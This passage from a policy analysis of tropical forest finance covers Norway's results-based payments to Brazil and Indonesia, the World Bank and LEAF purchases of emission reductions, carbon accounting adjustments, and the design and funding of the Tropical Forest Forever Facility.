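Faster spending also leaves less money for a hostile government to freeze. The fund approved 3.7 billion reais between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to BNDES's annual report on the fund. Pharo said in 2024 that the restructured fund protected donors against political change, but Lula had restored the committee with the same kind of decree Bolsonaro used to abolish it. The Supreme Court's ruling would help anyone challenging a second abolition, though the first challenge took years to have any effect.

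### Indonesia's letter of intent

Indonesia and Norway signed a letter of intent in Oslo in May 2010. It set out three phases, much like those the UN talks adopted later that year. Indonesia would first write a national strategy and create the institutions it needed. It would then change its policies, starting with a two-year moratorium on new concessions to convert natural forest and peatland. In the last phase, Norway would pay for verified emission reductions. The government introduced the moratorium in 2011 and eventually made it permanent.

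Indonesia took most of the decade to reach the last phase. Brazil was able to collect its first donation in 2009 because it already had two decades of satellite measurements, a large development bank and several years of falling deforestation. Indonesia had to build much of this first. It did not set up the Indonesian Environment Fund (BPDLH), the agency that was to receive Norway's money, until 2019.

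That year Norway agreed to pay 530 million kroner ($56 million) for emissions reductions between August 2016 and July 2017. *RI, Norway clash over $1 billion REDD deal* (Aqil, 2021) reports that Indonesia initially claimed a reduction of 4.8 million tonnes, while Norway's assessment put it at 11.2 million. At $5 a tonne, the higher figure raised the payment from $24 million to $56 million, so the measurement was no obstacle to payment.

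Indonesia expected the transfer from Norway in June 2020. It had still not arrived when the Indonesian government ended the agreement on 10 September 2021.

### Two accounts of the failure

Alue Dohong, Indonesia's deputy environment minister, accused Norway of adding requirements after verifying the result. He said Norwegian officials asked for documents showing how Indonesia would spend the money and for other operational details. They also sent a team to check whether BPDLH could manage it properly. He said that Indonesia had done its part in 2016 and 2017, and "the failing party" was the one that had not paid.

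In a statement quoted by Mongabay, Norway's government said it had been working with Indonesia on a legal agreement for transferring the money to the new agency. It said the talks were "constructive and progressing well" within both countries' regulations until Indonesia announced the termination. Norway had expected to make similarly large contributions in the following years.

These accounts are compatible. Norway did not deny asking for the documents, and its reference to regulations suggests that rules on public spending prompted at least some of the requests. It was reasonable to examine an agency that was barely two years old before sending it $56 million. But the two governments had known since 2010 that Norway would need somewhere to send the money. Because they left the terms of transfer until after the first result, Indonesia learned what else it had to do only after it had reduced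 its emissions. Norway could also have told Indonesian officials much earlier what checks the agency would have to pass.

Nadia Hadad, director of the Indonesian environmental group Madani, regretted the sudden end to the agreement but thought it understandable after such a long wait. The Indonesian government has since softened its account. In Antara News' *Indonesia, Norway deepen climate partnership with US$216M fund* (2026), forestry ministry adviser Haruni Krisnawati blames "institutional challenges and differing perspectives" and says that both countries ended the agreement, although Indonesia ended it alone in 2021.

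Indonesia could afford to leave the agreement. At $56 million a year, Norway would have taken about 18 years to pay $1 billion. BPDLH expected an estimated $214 million from international climate funds and another $60 million for work in the province of Jambi. Its director told Aqil that losing the Norwegian money would not disrupt BPDLH's programmes because it did not depend on a single source of funding.

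### The partnership of 2022

In August 2022 Norway wrote to Indonesia proposing a new agreement, and the two environment ministers signed it in Jakarta on 12 September. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *New bilateral partnership between Indonesia and Norway* (2022), Indonesia sets the strategy and manages the money, while Norway makes annual contributions directly to BPDLH. A third party verifies the emission reductions, and Norway pays for only "a portion" of them. The governments kept their existing measurement method for the years up to July 2020 and would agree on an updated one for later years.

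Norway and Indonesia still needed to conclude the legal agreement that had held up the first payment before Norway could transfer any money. Norway's minister, Espen Barth Eide, expected this to take three to four weeks (Eide (2022), in *Minister Eide's Statement on the occasion of the signing of MoU*), but it took just over five. The agreement covers transparency, compliance and dispute settlement, among other things, and gave Norway ten working days to transfer the $56 million. Officials had failed to settle these points in the fifteen months before the termination, so the main obstacle had probably not been technical.

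Indonesian campaigners were not satisfied with the new terms. Iqbal Damanik of Greenpeace Indonesia told Mongabay that the agreement did nothing to protect natural forest inside existing plantation concessions, of which there were more than 9.8 million hectares. He also wanted the government to recognise indigenous land rights before it accepted money for forests that indigenous people had protected. The agreement mentioned community participation but did not require the government to recognise those rights.

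By July 2026 Indonesia had received $216 million under the new agreement.

| Period of the reductions | Norway's payment |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | $56 million |
| 2017–18 and 2018–19 | $100 million |
| 2019–20 | $60 million |

In November 2026 Norway added $100 million for 2021–2023 at the climate conference in Antalya. Antara News' *Norway grants US$100 million for RI's success reducing deforestation* (2026) reported that Indonesia had received the money, but Harian Jogja's *Pembiayaan Iklim Indonesia-Norwegia Dukung Rehabilitasi 19.000 Hektare* (2026) still called it a commitment nine days later. This brings Norway's total for results to $316 million, less than a third of the maximum it offered in 2010. Norway's minister, Sigrun Aasland, also praised Indonesia's promise to recognise 1.4 million hectares of customary forest within four years, which partly addresses Damanik's second complaint.

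Aasland described deforestation in 2021–2023 as the lowest on record, but clearing had risen again by the time she announced the payment. The forestry ministry's figure for 2024 was about 50 per cent higher than the 115,500 hectares it had reported for 2019–20. Although Norway was entitled to reward the earlier years, a payment that arrives three years late does little to influence what officials do now. Joko Widodo, who was president when Indonesia achieved those reductions, had left office two years before the announcement.

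At the same conference, Indonesia agreed to sell Norway carbon credits for 12 million tonnes by 2038 (Hadi (2026), in *Indonesia, Norway strike carbon credit deal at COP31*). That deal does not involve forests and falls under the Paris Agreement's trading rules. Norway's forest payments, by contrast, are contributions that give it no credits to trade.

### Credibility on both sides

Under a results-based agreement, the recipient acts first and has to trust the payer to pay, and the payer then has to trust the recipient to use the money as agreed. Norway's difficulties with Indonesia arose before payment, and those with Brazil mostly after it.

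| | Brazil | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| First payment for results | 2009 | 2022 |
| Institution receiving the money | BNDES, an established bank | BPDLH, a new agency |
| Who broke off | Norway, in August 2019 | Indonesia, in September 2021 |
| Stated reason | Brazil had abolished the committees | Norway had not paid |
| Next Norwegian payment | 2024 | 2022 |

Norway gave Brazil more than it had originally offered, and Norwegian governments of both the left and the right made the payments. But Indonesia waited more than five years after the end of the first measured year for its money. A forest country that has to pay inspectors or compensate companies in the meantime needs its own funds or a lender willing to accept the risk of administrative delay. Norway and Indonesia could have reduced this risk by approving the receiving agency and signing the transfer terms before the first measured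 year began.

Brazil's record shows that a government's promise may do little to bind its successor. The fund had an experienced bank, regular audits and ten years of cooperation behind it, but a new president disabled it within months. Norway's main protection was paying in instalments, which let it withhold the next one. It could also stop new spending from the fund's balance, but the agreements gave it no way to make an unwilling government protect the forest.

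Neither country permanently lost its money by breaking off cooperation. The Amazon Fund's balance remained invested while BNDES could not approve new projects, and Brazil could use it again as soon as a friendlier president took office. Indonesia received the same $56 million a little over a year after ending the letter of intent, under terms centred on its own agency and strategy. Officials in either country could reasonably conclude that Norway wants these partnerships enough to return to them. That willingness makes Norway's offers more believable but weakens its threat to leave, because a government that breaks the terms can expect a later one to get the money back.

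## World Bank and LEAF purchases of forest results

Norway and Indonesia took about three years to settle how $56 million would reach an Indonesian agency. A buyer with many sellers can instead write its payment terms once and offer them to every country. The World Bank has done this since 2011 through the Carbon Fund of its Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF), which spends donors' money. The LEAF Coalition, a group of governments and companies, started in 2021. Each uses one accounting standard and one intermediary for all its contracts.

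### The World Bank's standard contract

The FCPF began in 2008 with a Readiness Fund, since closed, which gave countries grants to prepare for REDD+. Climate Funds Update's figures imply that these grants totaled about $314 million.

The Carbon Fund buys the results. Its 11 donors had paid in $874.5 million by June 2025, according to the *Forest Carbon Partnership Facility Carbon Fund Annual Review 2024-2025* by the British energy department (DESNZ), one of those donors. The fund first selected 18 countries, but Mexico, Nicaragua and Peru left. The other 15 signed contracts at $5 a tonne, the same price the Amazon Fund uses, and having one price for every seller avoids negotiating it with each country.

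FCPF's guidelines set out the same steps for every seller. A country submits an outline and signs a letter of intent, which gives the fund the first right to negotiate. The country then writes a full programme document. Independent experts assess it, and the donors decide whether to offer a contract. After each reporting period, the country submits a monitoring report. The World Bank hires an accredited firm to check the report, visit the country and list errors for officials to correct. Once the firm is satisfied, the Bank issues the tonnes in its own registry, sets some aside for the buffer and pays for those the country signs over.

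The same firm checks the reference level and the first result together. At that point the country may still make technical corrections to the level, of the kinds the fund allows. Better data can justify a correction, but the country already knows its actual emissions when it proposes one.

### From result to payment in Ghana

Ghana agreed to sell 10 million tonnes for $50 million. The table covers the contract's four reporting periods, with tonnages from FCPF (2026).

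| Period | Minimum under the contract | Reported result | Value at $5 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–December 2019 | 300,000 | 972,456 | $4.9 million | Delivered |
| 2020–21 | 2,700,000 | 3,379,161 | $16.9 million | Delivered |
| 2022–23 | 4,500,000 | 3,754,513 | $18.8 million | Awaiting verification |
| 2024 | 2,500,000 | – | – | Not yet reported |

The Bank paid for the 2019 result in its 2022–23 financial year, about three years after the period ended. DESNZ gives the sum as $4.8 million. Ghana has now delivered 44 per cent of the contract, and that share is worth almost $22 million. If the verifiers accept the result for 2022–23, Ghana needs another 1.9 million tonnes from 2024 to earn the full $50 million.

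In July 2024, Mozambique's contract was also for 10 million tonnes and $50 million (FCPF 2024). The Bank then cut it to 1.77 million tonnes, worth $8.8 million, because of a reversal in Zambézia province, where emissions in 2021–22 exceeded the reference level. It has bought 1.4 million of those tonnes for about $7 million. The reversal did not threaten other countries' results because the fund's shared buffer held 22 million tonnes.

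Mozambique's case shows how much risk a results-based contract leaves with the seller. When the programme failed, the donors kept about $41 million, while Mozambique had to bear whatever it had spent expecting to receive it.

### Why delivery is behind schedule

By 1 July 2026 the Carbon Fund had contracts for 132.4 million tonnes of emission reductions, worth $662 million. Thirteen of the 15 countries had delivered 81.8 million tonnes, or 62 per cent, worth $409 million at $5 a tonne. The fund had paid $235 million by June 2025. Much of the increase since then came from Indonesia, which completed a $110 million sale of reductions in the province of East Kalimantan (FCPF 2026). Indonesia had made those reductions in 2019 and 2020.

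The contracts originally covered 144 million tonnes. Almost all of the decline comes from the cut to Mozambique's contract and a cut to the Dominican Republic's from 5 million tonnes to 1.4 million. DESNZ attributes the Dominican cut to better data and to early assumptions that left too little time to build institutions and find funding.

No contract covers reductions made after December 2024, so the tonnes still owed must come from past years. Countries have reported 14.7 million of those tonnes and are waiting for verification. They have not reported results for the remaining 36 million, and some of those reductions were probably never made.

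Payment is still slow under standard contracts, because much of the delay now comes from checking the results. By June 2025 countries had submitted 22 monitoring reports against a target of 31, and verifiers had approved 15 against a target of 27. DESNZ blames a shortage of accredited firms, their inexperience, and slow and complicated procedures. By the same date the fund had earned $108 million from investing donors' money, nearly half as much as it had paid to forest countries.

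To ease the wait for payment, the World Bank can advance part of the price. In 2022–23 it advanced $20.9 million to Indonesia, $3 million to Laos and $1 million to Côte d'Ivoire.

Governments may hold the money for a while before distributing it. By June 2025 countries had passed on only 26 per cent of the benefits to the people and agencies named in their sharing plans. Some intended recipients had no legal agreement with the programme or no bank account. The average includes some successes, such as Vietnam, where more than 70 per cent of recipients belong to ethnic minorities.

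### Tonnes the World Bank does not buy

A country owns any verified tonnes beyond its contract. The fund can buy some of these and has bought 1.6 million. By July 2026, countries could sell another 21.6 million elsewhere, including 9.6 million from Côte d'Ivoire, 4.9 million from Vietnam and 4.2 million from Indonesia.

To sell these tonnes, the country asks the World Bank to cancel them in its registry. Verra or ART, which operates the TREES standard, then reissues them in its own registry as credits that refer to the old serial numbers. The cancellation prevents the country from selling the same tonne through both registries.

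Costa Rica made the first such sale in 2024–25, of 100,000 tonnes to a company in the LEAF Coalition. In June 2025 the donors also let it keep 4.6 million of the 5.1 million tonnes it still owed them and offer those on the market. If Costa Rica finds buyers at $10 a tonne, it will earn $23 million more than under its contract. It has promised to share the income under its existing plan and to apply LEAF's conditions on buyers.

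Airlines may provide more demand. ISFL (2026), another World Bank forest programme, reported in April that ICAO had approved FCPF credits for use in its airline offsetting scheme for 2024–2026. DESNZ had hoped for approval in 2025 because it expected this to raise prices. It is still uncertain whether airlines will want 20 million forest credits, and the only completed private sale that DESNZ describes is Costa Rica's.

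### How LEAF buys credits

The members of LEAF (Lowering Emissions by Accelerating Forest finance) are Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and more than 30 companies. Together they have committed over $1 billion. A non-profit called Emergent signs the contracts with forest governments and finds buyers for the credits. LEAF relies on TREES for its accounting rules.

Only national and state governments can sell forest results, as Forest Trends (2025) explains in a guide for forest communities. Each government submits a proposal, which must pass a technical assessment. By the LEAF Coalition's count, proposals from 28 governments have passed, ten governments have signed letters of intent, and five have gone on to sign purchase agreements.

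A seller must also register with ART and have its results certified. The Brazilian state of Pará began this process in November 2025, when it submitted a registration document and a monitoring report in which it claimed an emission reduction of 38 million tonnes in 2023 (Nascimento (2025), in *Pará begins international certification of emission reductions*). Independent auditors check the reported emissions and the crediting level, which is the TREES term for the reference level. ART then deducts tonnes for leakage, uncertainty and the buffer, and issues the rest as credits.

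Pará's claim for that year is three times the roughly 12 million credits that LEAF expects from the state for all of 2023 to 2026, according to e-mc2.gr's *Amazon state that will host COP30 strikes “largest carbon credit sale in history”*. Even after large deductions, one good year could supply all the credits in the contract. Pará would then need other buyers to earn anything from clearing less forest in the remaining years.

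The floor price works as a purchase guarantee. NICFI's *Costa Rica* describes Norway's promise to buy 1 million Costa Rican credits at $10 each. If companies offer $14, they buy the credits and Norway pays nothing, but if the best offer is $7, Norway buys them at $10. Norway would pay at most $10 million, and Costa Rica can plan on receiving at least that much once it has the credits.

### Which sellers LEAF has paid

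Costa Rica and Ghana signed the first LEAF agreements in December 2023, together worth more than $60 million (LEAF Coalition, *Costa Rica and Ghana agree landmark deals to supply forest carbon credits*, 2023). Ecuador has also signed but is not in the table.

| Seller | Agreement | Price or value | TREES credits issued by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | December 2023 | $10 guaranteed for 1 million credits | Just under 1.1 million |
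| Ghana | December 2023 | About $43 million for 4 million credits | 6.57 million |
| Pará | 2024 | $15 a credit, up to $180 million | None |
| Nepal | January 2026 | Up to $55 million for up to 4 million credits | None |

The value of Nepal's agreement comes from *Latham Advises on Landmark Forest Protection Funding in Nepal* (2026), by Latham & Watkins, Emergent's law firm. The Annapurna Express' *Nepal signs Emission Reductions Purchase Agreement with LEAF Coalition* gives it as $40 million or more, which is $10 a credit. Emergent also reached an agreement with Côte d'Ivoire in November 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *Latham Advises on Landmark Forest Protection Funding in Africa*, 2025), but LEAF does not count it among the five.

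LEAF was slow to produce any money. An evaluation for DESNZ found that it had signed four agreements and sold no credits, against targets of six agreements and six sales by the end of 2024. The evaluation also criticised the lack of information about what companies had committed to pay, and a governance structure that favoured companies over forest governments. *Costa Rica becomes the first country in the world*, by EDF, an American environmental group that has backed LEAF from the start, calls the model proven now that ART has issued Costa Rica's credits. But LEAF has signed agreements for only about $300 million of the $1 billion.

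ART issued those credits on 17 June 2026 (Carbon Pulse's *Forest carbon standard issues over 1 mln credits to Costa Rica* (2026)). NICFI and EDF announced that LEAF could now pay Costa Rica, but neither gave an amount paid. At the floor price, the credits are worth about $11 million. ART issued Ghana's credits in November, and the country's $43 million was still due when it announced them. Pará cannot receive payment for credits until ART issues them. LEAF offers some sellers advances, but a 2024 Brazilian law bars states from selling unverified credits in advance. IETA (2026), an emissions trading association, reports that private firms have tried to fill this funding gap by arranging to buy future credits.

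### Speed, price and risk

Costa Rica sold reductions from 2018 and 2019 through both schemes. The World Bank made its first payment, of $16.4 million, in 2022–23, and ART issued the credits for LEAF about three and a half years later. At 5 per cent interest, the World Bank's $5 would grow to about $5.90 in that time, so a seller able to wait would still prefer LEAF's $10. LEAF did not cause all of the delay, because it signed its agreement with Costa Rica only at the end of 2023.

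| | Carbon Fund | LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| Price per tonne | $5 | $10 or more |
| Contracts | 15 | 5 |
| Progress in 2026 | 81.8 million tonnes delivered | 7.7 million credits issued to sellers |
| Source of money | Donors' deposits | Company purchases and government guarantees |
| Accounting standard | FCPF's own | TREES |

The Carbon Fund is the safer buyer because it has already received most of its funding. LEAF depends on companies wanting the credits, and its guarantees cover only a fixed quantity. Under either scheme, the seller earns nothing from a result that fails verification.

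Some of the reductions happened before any agreement to buy them, as with Norway's first payment to the Amazon Fund. Costa Rica's TREES credits cover 2017 to 2019 (UN-REDD's *Costa Rica becomes first country to verify REDD+ removals under ART-TREES* (2026)), before LEAF existed. Pará's agreement, signed in 2024, includes reductions from 2023.

### Who may claim the reduction

Since both schemes paid for Costa Rican results from 2018 and 2019, their administrators have to make sure that no tonne appears in both registries. Double counting can also arise between a national payment and a provincial one. Norway paid Indonesia for national results in 2019–20, while the Carbon Fund bought results from East Kalimantan for some of the same months. Norway pays for only part of Indonesia's result, so the province's tonnes could be excluded.

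Registries can stop a country from selling the same tonne of emission reductions twice, but not from selling it and also counting it towards its own climate target. The Carbon Fund avoids this double counting for many of its purchases because some donors hold their tonnes in accounts that do not allow trading and transfer them back to the forest country, which can use them for its own target. Other donors may sell the tonnes they receive.

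When a country buys emission reductions to count toward its own climate target, the Paris Agreement's trading rules require a corresponding adjustment. The seller adds the tonnes it has sold to its reported emissions, and the buyer subtracts them from its own. For example, if a forest country cuts its emissions from 100 million tonnes to 90 million by clearing less forest, and sells 4 million tonnes of the reduction, it reports 94 million.

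| Million tonnes | Forest country | Buying country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Actual emissions | 90 | 54 | 144 |
| Reported without an adjustment | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Reported with an adjustment | 94 | 50 | 144 |

Without the adjustment, both countries appear to meet their targets even though their combined reductions fall 4 million tonnes short. The adjustment corrects this, but the forest country must then cut another 4 million tonnes to meet its target. If those cuts cost $30 a tonne, the country loses $20 on each forest tonne it sold at $10. A government may therefore prefer a lower price from a donor that lets it count the reduction toward its own target.

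A company's purchase is harder to classify. If a retailer buys credits to support a claim about its climate record, the country where it operates does not subtract them from its national emissions, so two governments do not count the same tonne. But if the retailer says the credits cancel out its emissions, and the forest country counts the same reduction toward its own target, the forest country can cut less elsewhere and the retailer's claim is false.

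Credits that airlines use as offsets require an adjustment. Before the World Bank labels FCPF credits for airline use, the forest country must promise in writing not to count them towards its target. It must also prove that it has made the adjustment or provide a guarantee from an insurer, such as the World Bank Group's political risk agency. The FCPF checks the country's reports to the UN within a year of their due date. If the adjustment is missing, the FCPF buys and cancels replacement credits at the guarantor's expense. ART also labels credits for airlines, including 9.1 million that it issued to Guyana for 2023 (Newsroom's *Guyana secures new milestone* (2026)).

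How much an adjustment protects the climate depends on the seller's target. In the example, the forest country has to replace the tonnes it sold, so total emissions fall to 140 million even if clearing would have fallen without the sale. If its target had been 100 million, it could report 94 million and meet the target without further cuts. The buying country would still emit its extra 4 million tonnes, and nothing would offset them if clearing would have fallen anyway.

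## The Tropical Forest Forever Facility: payment per hectare of standing forest

Norway, the World Bank and LEAF all pay for the gap between a reference level and actual emissions. Brazil proposed the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) in 2023 and launched it at the Belém climate conference in November 2025. The TFFF would instead pay about $4 a year for each hectare of forest still standing and deduct a fine for each hectare cleared. Satellites can observe both areas, so nobody has to estimate how much a country would have cleared without the money.

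Kenneth Lay, a former World Bank treasurer, suggested a similar fund about 15 years earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025). A 2018 version, *Creating a Multilateral Wealth Fund for a Global Public Good*, measured each country's deforestation against a benchmark that investors would set in advance, whereas Brazil's formula has no such benchmark.

### The payment rule

The offer is open to up to 74 developing countries, which together have more than a billion hectares of tropical and subtropical moist forest. According to the summary of Brazil's third concept note, TFFF (2025), a country qualifies if it clears no more than 0.5 per cent of this forest a year, averaged over three years, and the rate is falling when it joins.

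If a country's deforestation rate is below 0.3 per cent, it loses the payment on 100 hectares, or $400, for each hectare cleared. If the rate is between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent, it loses the payment on 200 hectares, or $800. For each hectare degraded by fire, it loses the payment on 35 hectares, or $140.

A country with 50 million hectares of forest and no fires would receive $200 million if it cleared nothing. If it cleared 0.2 per cent of the forest, or 100,000 hectares, it would lose $40 million and receive $160 million. At 0.4 per cent, the payment would depend on whether the higher fine applies to every cleared hectare or only to those above 0.3 per cent.

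| Clearing rate | Hectares cleared | Payment if the higher fine applies only above 0.3% | Payment if it applies to every hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100,000 | $160 million | $160 million |
| Just over 0.3% | 150,000 | $140 million | $80 million |
| 0.4% | 200,000 | $100 million | $40 million |
| 0.5% | 250,000 | $60 million | 0 |

The concept note's summary could mean that the higher fine applies to all clearing once the total passes 0.3 per cent, or only to the clearing above that level. Inesc's *TFFF* (2025), an analysis by a Brazilian policy institute, and the UN Decade on Ecosystem Restoration both describe the second rule. It is more sensible, because under the first a single extra hectare could cost the country $60 million.

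The facility's interim board adopted a charter in July 2026, but the announcement, TFFF (2026), does not mention the fines. The detailed rules belong in an Operations Manual. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is leading work on the manual's eligibility and monitoring sections, still described it as forthcoming in November (FAO's *Forest Monitoring*).

### The role of past deforestation

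A country's past clearing can affect whether it is paid, but not how much. Inesc reports that a member's deforestation rate when it joins becomes its ceiling, with exceptions for events such as natural disasters, and that the rate must not rise from year to year. A country that breaks these rules receives nothing. If it breaks them for more than two years, the facility suspends it for at least three.

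Applied strictly, the second rule would be much harsher than the fines. If the deforestation rate of the country in the example rose from 0.2 to 0.21 per cent, it would clear another 5,000 hectares. The ordinary fine for those hectares would be $2 million, but under the second rule the country would lose its whole payment of $158 million. An increase that small could easily be a measurement error. Using a three-year average for this rule too would reduce the risk of a country losing its payment because of such an error.

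The 0.5 per cent limit looks lax by comparison. A country could clear that much every year, lose about 5 per cent of its forest in a decade and still qualify, but the fines would take at least 70 per cent of its payment. The designers plan to review the rules three years after the first payment and every five years after that, and to tighten some of them.

A much lower limit would exclude many of the countries that are clearing the most forest. The UN Decade on Ecosystem Restoration estimates that only 20 of the 74 countries would qualify immediately even at 0.5 per cent. Plant-for-the-Planet's *Mapping the TFFF* gives Brazil a deforestation rate of 0.47 per cent, just within that limit. Project Drawdown also objects, in *What to know about the Tropical Forest Forever Facility from COP30*, that a percentage limit favours large countries, since a million hectares is a far smaller share of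 Brazil's forest than of Ghana's.

### The fine and the income from ranching

The fine matters more than the $4 when a government decides whether to let someone clear another hectare. The government would lose $400 at once and $4 in every later year, and those later payments are worth another $80 at 5 per cent interest. Critics often compare the $4 with what farmers earn. Frederic Hache of the EU Green Finance Observatory, a think tank, told Carbon Brief that the amount was "ridiculous and not enough to displace alternatives" such as export crops.

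| For one hectare | Present value |
|---|---|
| TFFF payments lost, below 0.3% | $480 |
| TFFF payments lost, above 0.3% | $880 |
| Ranching at $50 a year | $1,000 |
| Amazon Fund's price | $1,835 |
| Soy | $3,600 |

The fine is therefore less than the compensation even a low-profit ranch would need. It could still influence a government that relies on policing instead of compensation. At 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, fines of $400 and $800 a hectare equal $1.33 and $2.67 a tonne. The higher fine is slightly above the $2.50 charge that sharply reduced emissions in Araujo and colleagues' simulation, but landholders paid that charge, whereas the TFFF would fine the government.

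Bård Harstad, an economist at Stanford University, points out that the facility would have no influence on a government that had already lost its whole payment. His 2025 paper, *Improving Tropical Forest Financing*, proposes loans instead of grants. The country would receive money at the start and repay it with interest only if deforestation exceeded an agreed threshold. A later government that cleared forest beyond that threshold would owe money, whereas under the TFFF it would only miss a payment. In Harstad's model, such loans achieve the same conservation for 20 to 32 per cent of the cost of grants.

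The saving depends on later governments repaying what they owe. Harstad accepts that some might default, and suggests giving these loans priority over a country's other debts. Uruguay has sold bonds on a similar principle since 2022. Their interest rate of 5.75 per cent changes by only 0.15 percentage points for each environmental target the country meets or misses, and one of those targets concerns forest area. Harstad wants the rate to vary much more.

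### Paying for forest that nobody would have cleared

Most of the money would go to forest that was in no immediate danger. Suppose the facility persuades the country in the example to clear 0.2 per cent of its forest instead of 0.25 per cent. That saves 25,000 hectares for $160 million, or $6,400 a hectare, about three and a half times the Amazon Fund's price. If the country would have cleared 0.2 per cent anyway, the payment saves no forest. The facility can calculate payments without a counterfactual, but its sponsors need one to measure how much forest those payments save.

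Project Drawdown adds that such low payments could steer governments towards protecting remote areas, where the risk of clearing is lowest. A government can collect most of the money while doing little at the deforestation frontier, although fines for clearing anywhere in the eligible forest reduce its total payment.

Vista Analyse (2025), a study for Rainforest Foundation Norway, defends paying for all rainforest because REDD+ gives countries little reason to preserve forest that is not under pressure. Paying for all rainforest would help countries such as Guyana without a dispute over how much they might have cleared, and would remove the advantage of having cleared a lot in the past. The facility will not issue carbon credits, so nobody could use a payment for safe forest as an offset.

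The facility will not replace REDD+, and a country could receive money from both for the same fall in deforestation. Inesc worries that investors and governments will prefer the new fund because it offers them a return, leaving less money for the older schemes.

### What counts as standing forest

Under the concept note, land counts as forest if tree crowns cover at least 20 to 30 per cent of it. Forest ecologists cited by Carbon Brief called this threshold "not scientifically credible" because countries could receive payments while companies logged primary forest. Fern's *Tropical Forest Forever Facility briefing note* objects that crowns may cover more than 80 per cent of a primary forest, so loggers could remove much of the canopy before the country lost any money.

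The facility's designers reply that a low threshold gives countries a reason to protect open forest. That is a good argument for including such forest, but it does not justify letting a country thin dense forest without a fine. A separate threshold for each forest type would deal with both problems but would complicate the rules.

Fire is the only form of degradation that the facility would penalise at first. The designers chose it because people start most forest fires and satellites can detect the damage over large areas. The facility could add other kinds of degradation later, and FAO is developing better ways to measure them.

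The choice of map can also change a country's payment. According to Plans for the Planet's *Three days to TFFF launch*, Myanmar has three times as much eligible forest in a model based on Global Forest Watch data as in one based on the European Union's map. Countries may use their own monitoring systems if they meet the facility's standards. Governments that once argued for a high reference level would therefore have a reason to argue for a favourable map. However, outsiders can check a map against satellite images more easily than they can check a forecast.

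Drier forests and savannas are not eligible. If Brazilian farmers moved from the Amazon to the Cerrado, the fines would fall even if the total area cleared stayed the same. Inesc reports that countries would have to monitor at least 90 per cent of their ineligible forest and that the board could suspend payments if clearing there passed a certain level. The Operations Manual is supposed to set that level.

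### Borrowing money to pay for forests

The payments would come from investment profits. Under Brazil's full plan, governments and philanthropies, which the facility calls sponsors, would provide $25 billion, mostly as cheap long-term loans. The facility's investment arm would then borrow up to $100 billion by selling bonds to private investors. It would invest the $125 billion in higher-yielding bonds, largely from developing countries, and keep the difference between its returns and its borrowing costs.

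Global Forest Coalition's *TFFF* gives the calculation from the first concept note. A return of 7.5 per cent on $125 billion is $9.375 billion a year. Private investors and sponsors would receive about $5.375 billion of this, leaving $4 billion for a billion hectares of forest.

The facility pays bondholders first, then sponsors, and forest countries last. A small fall in returns therefore causes a large fall in forest payments if the amount owed to investors stays the same.

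| Return on investments | Income | Left for forests | Available per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | $9.4 billion | $4 billion | $4.00 |
| 6.5% | $8.1 billion | $2.75 billion | $2.75 |
| 5.5% | $6.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.50 |
| 4.3% | $5.4 billion | 0 | 0 |

The fines give the fund some protection against low returns. Plans for the Planet estimates that at current deforestation rates countries would qualify for only $2.7 billion a year, so the fund could save the remaining $1.3 billion for years when returns are low. At a return of 6.5 per cent, it could still pay every country the full rate. If returns fell further, it would reduce the payment per hectare and might make up the difference later. Forest countries would never have to cover the fund's losses.

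Sponsors' money would absorb losses before private investors' money did, which should allow the fund to borrow cheaply. But the economists Max Alexander Matthey and Aidan Hollis warned, in an article cited by Carbon Brief, that a debt crisis in developing countries could wipe out the sponsors' money and stop the forest payments. Forest countries might then lose this income when their budgets were under most strain. The fines are multiples of the payment per hectare, so they would shrink too, and clearing forest would become cheaper for governments.

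Harstad thinks governments that want to protect forests should pay forest countries directly, because requiring them to also invest in risky bonds is inefficient. Direct payments would make the forest countries' income more reliable, but governments have shown little willingness to give close to $4 billion a year. The multilateral REDD+ funds have approved less than $300 million a year on average.

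### The charter and the share for forest communities

The charter requires equal representation of sponsors and forest countries on the board. The board has seven members so far and may have up to 12 during the initial phase and 18 once the facility is operating. Norway and Brazil co-chair it. The World Bank is the trustee and will host the secretariat, while Luxembourg will host the investment arm, according to Carbon Pulse's *Multilateral forest facility's investment arm finds host in Luxembourg* (2026).

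Each country must pass on at least 20 per cent of its payments to indigenous peoples and local communities, or at least $32 million for the country that receives $160 million. Within a year of joining, each country must create a separate account and a national committee of community representatives to decide how to use the money. If it does not, it cannot receive payments the following year.

Indigenous groups disagree about how much influence they had on these rules. The designers say they developed the 20 per cent requirement with indigenous and community representatives, and the Global Alliance of Territorial Communities contributed to the concept notes. But leaders of COIAB, which represents indigenous organisations in the Brazilian Amazon, told Inesc that nobody had consulted them about the percentage. The chair of the communities' advisory council can attend the facility's board meetings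 but cannot vote.

Global Forest Coalition's *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026) reports that 205 organisations signed a statement rejecting the facility. The coalition objects to the facility's reliance on private investment and developing countries' debt.

### Pledges and the first payments

By the climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, the facility had attracted pledges of $7.8 billion, against a target of $10 billion for the year. Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) reports that the facility's supporters were now promoting a first stage of $50 billion instead of the full $125 billion. The only new money at the forest leaders' summit there was $88 million from philanthropies. A few days later, Canada promised up to C$560 million, or roughly US$400 million, over four years (EconoTimes' *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility* (2026)),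 which still left the total below the target.

Norway has offered the largest loan, of up to $3 billion, but only if sponsor countries raise at least $10 billion by the end of 2026. According to *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2026), from Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, Norway will also provide no more than 20 per cent of the total, the risk to its loan must be acceptable, and parliament must approve the loan.

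The 20 per cent limit may make the gap larger than it looks. If the total is $10 billion, Norway will lend at most $2 billion and others must provide $8 billion. The ministry's June total of $6.8 billion included Norway's $3 billion offer. If the $7.8 billion also includes that offer in full, other sponsors had pledged only $4.8 billion before Canada's announcement. Indonesia's $1 billion is also conditional, because its government is waiting for Brazil to pay its contribution first.

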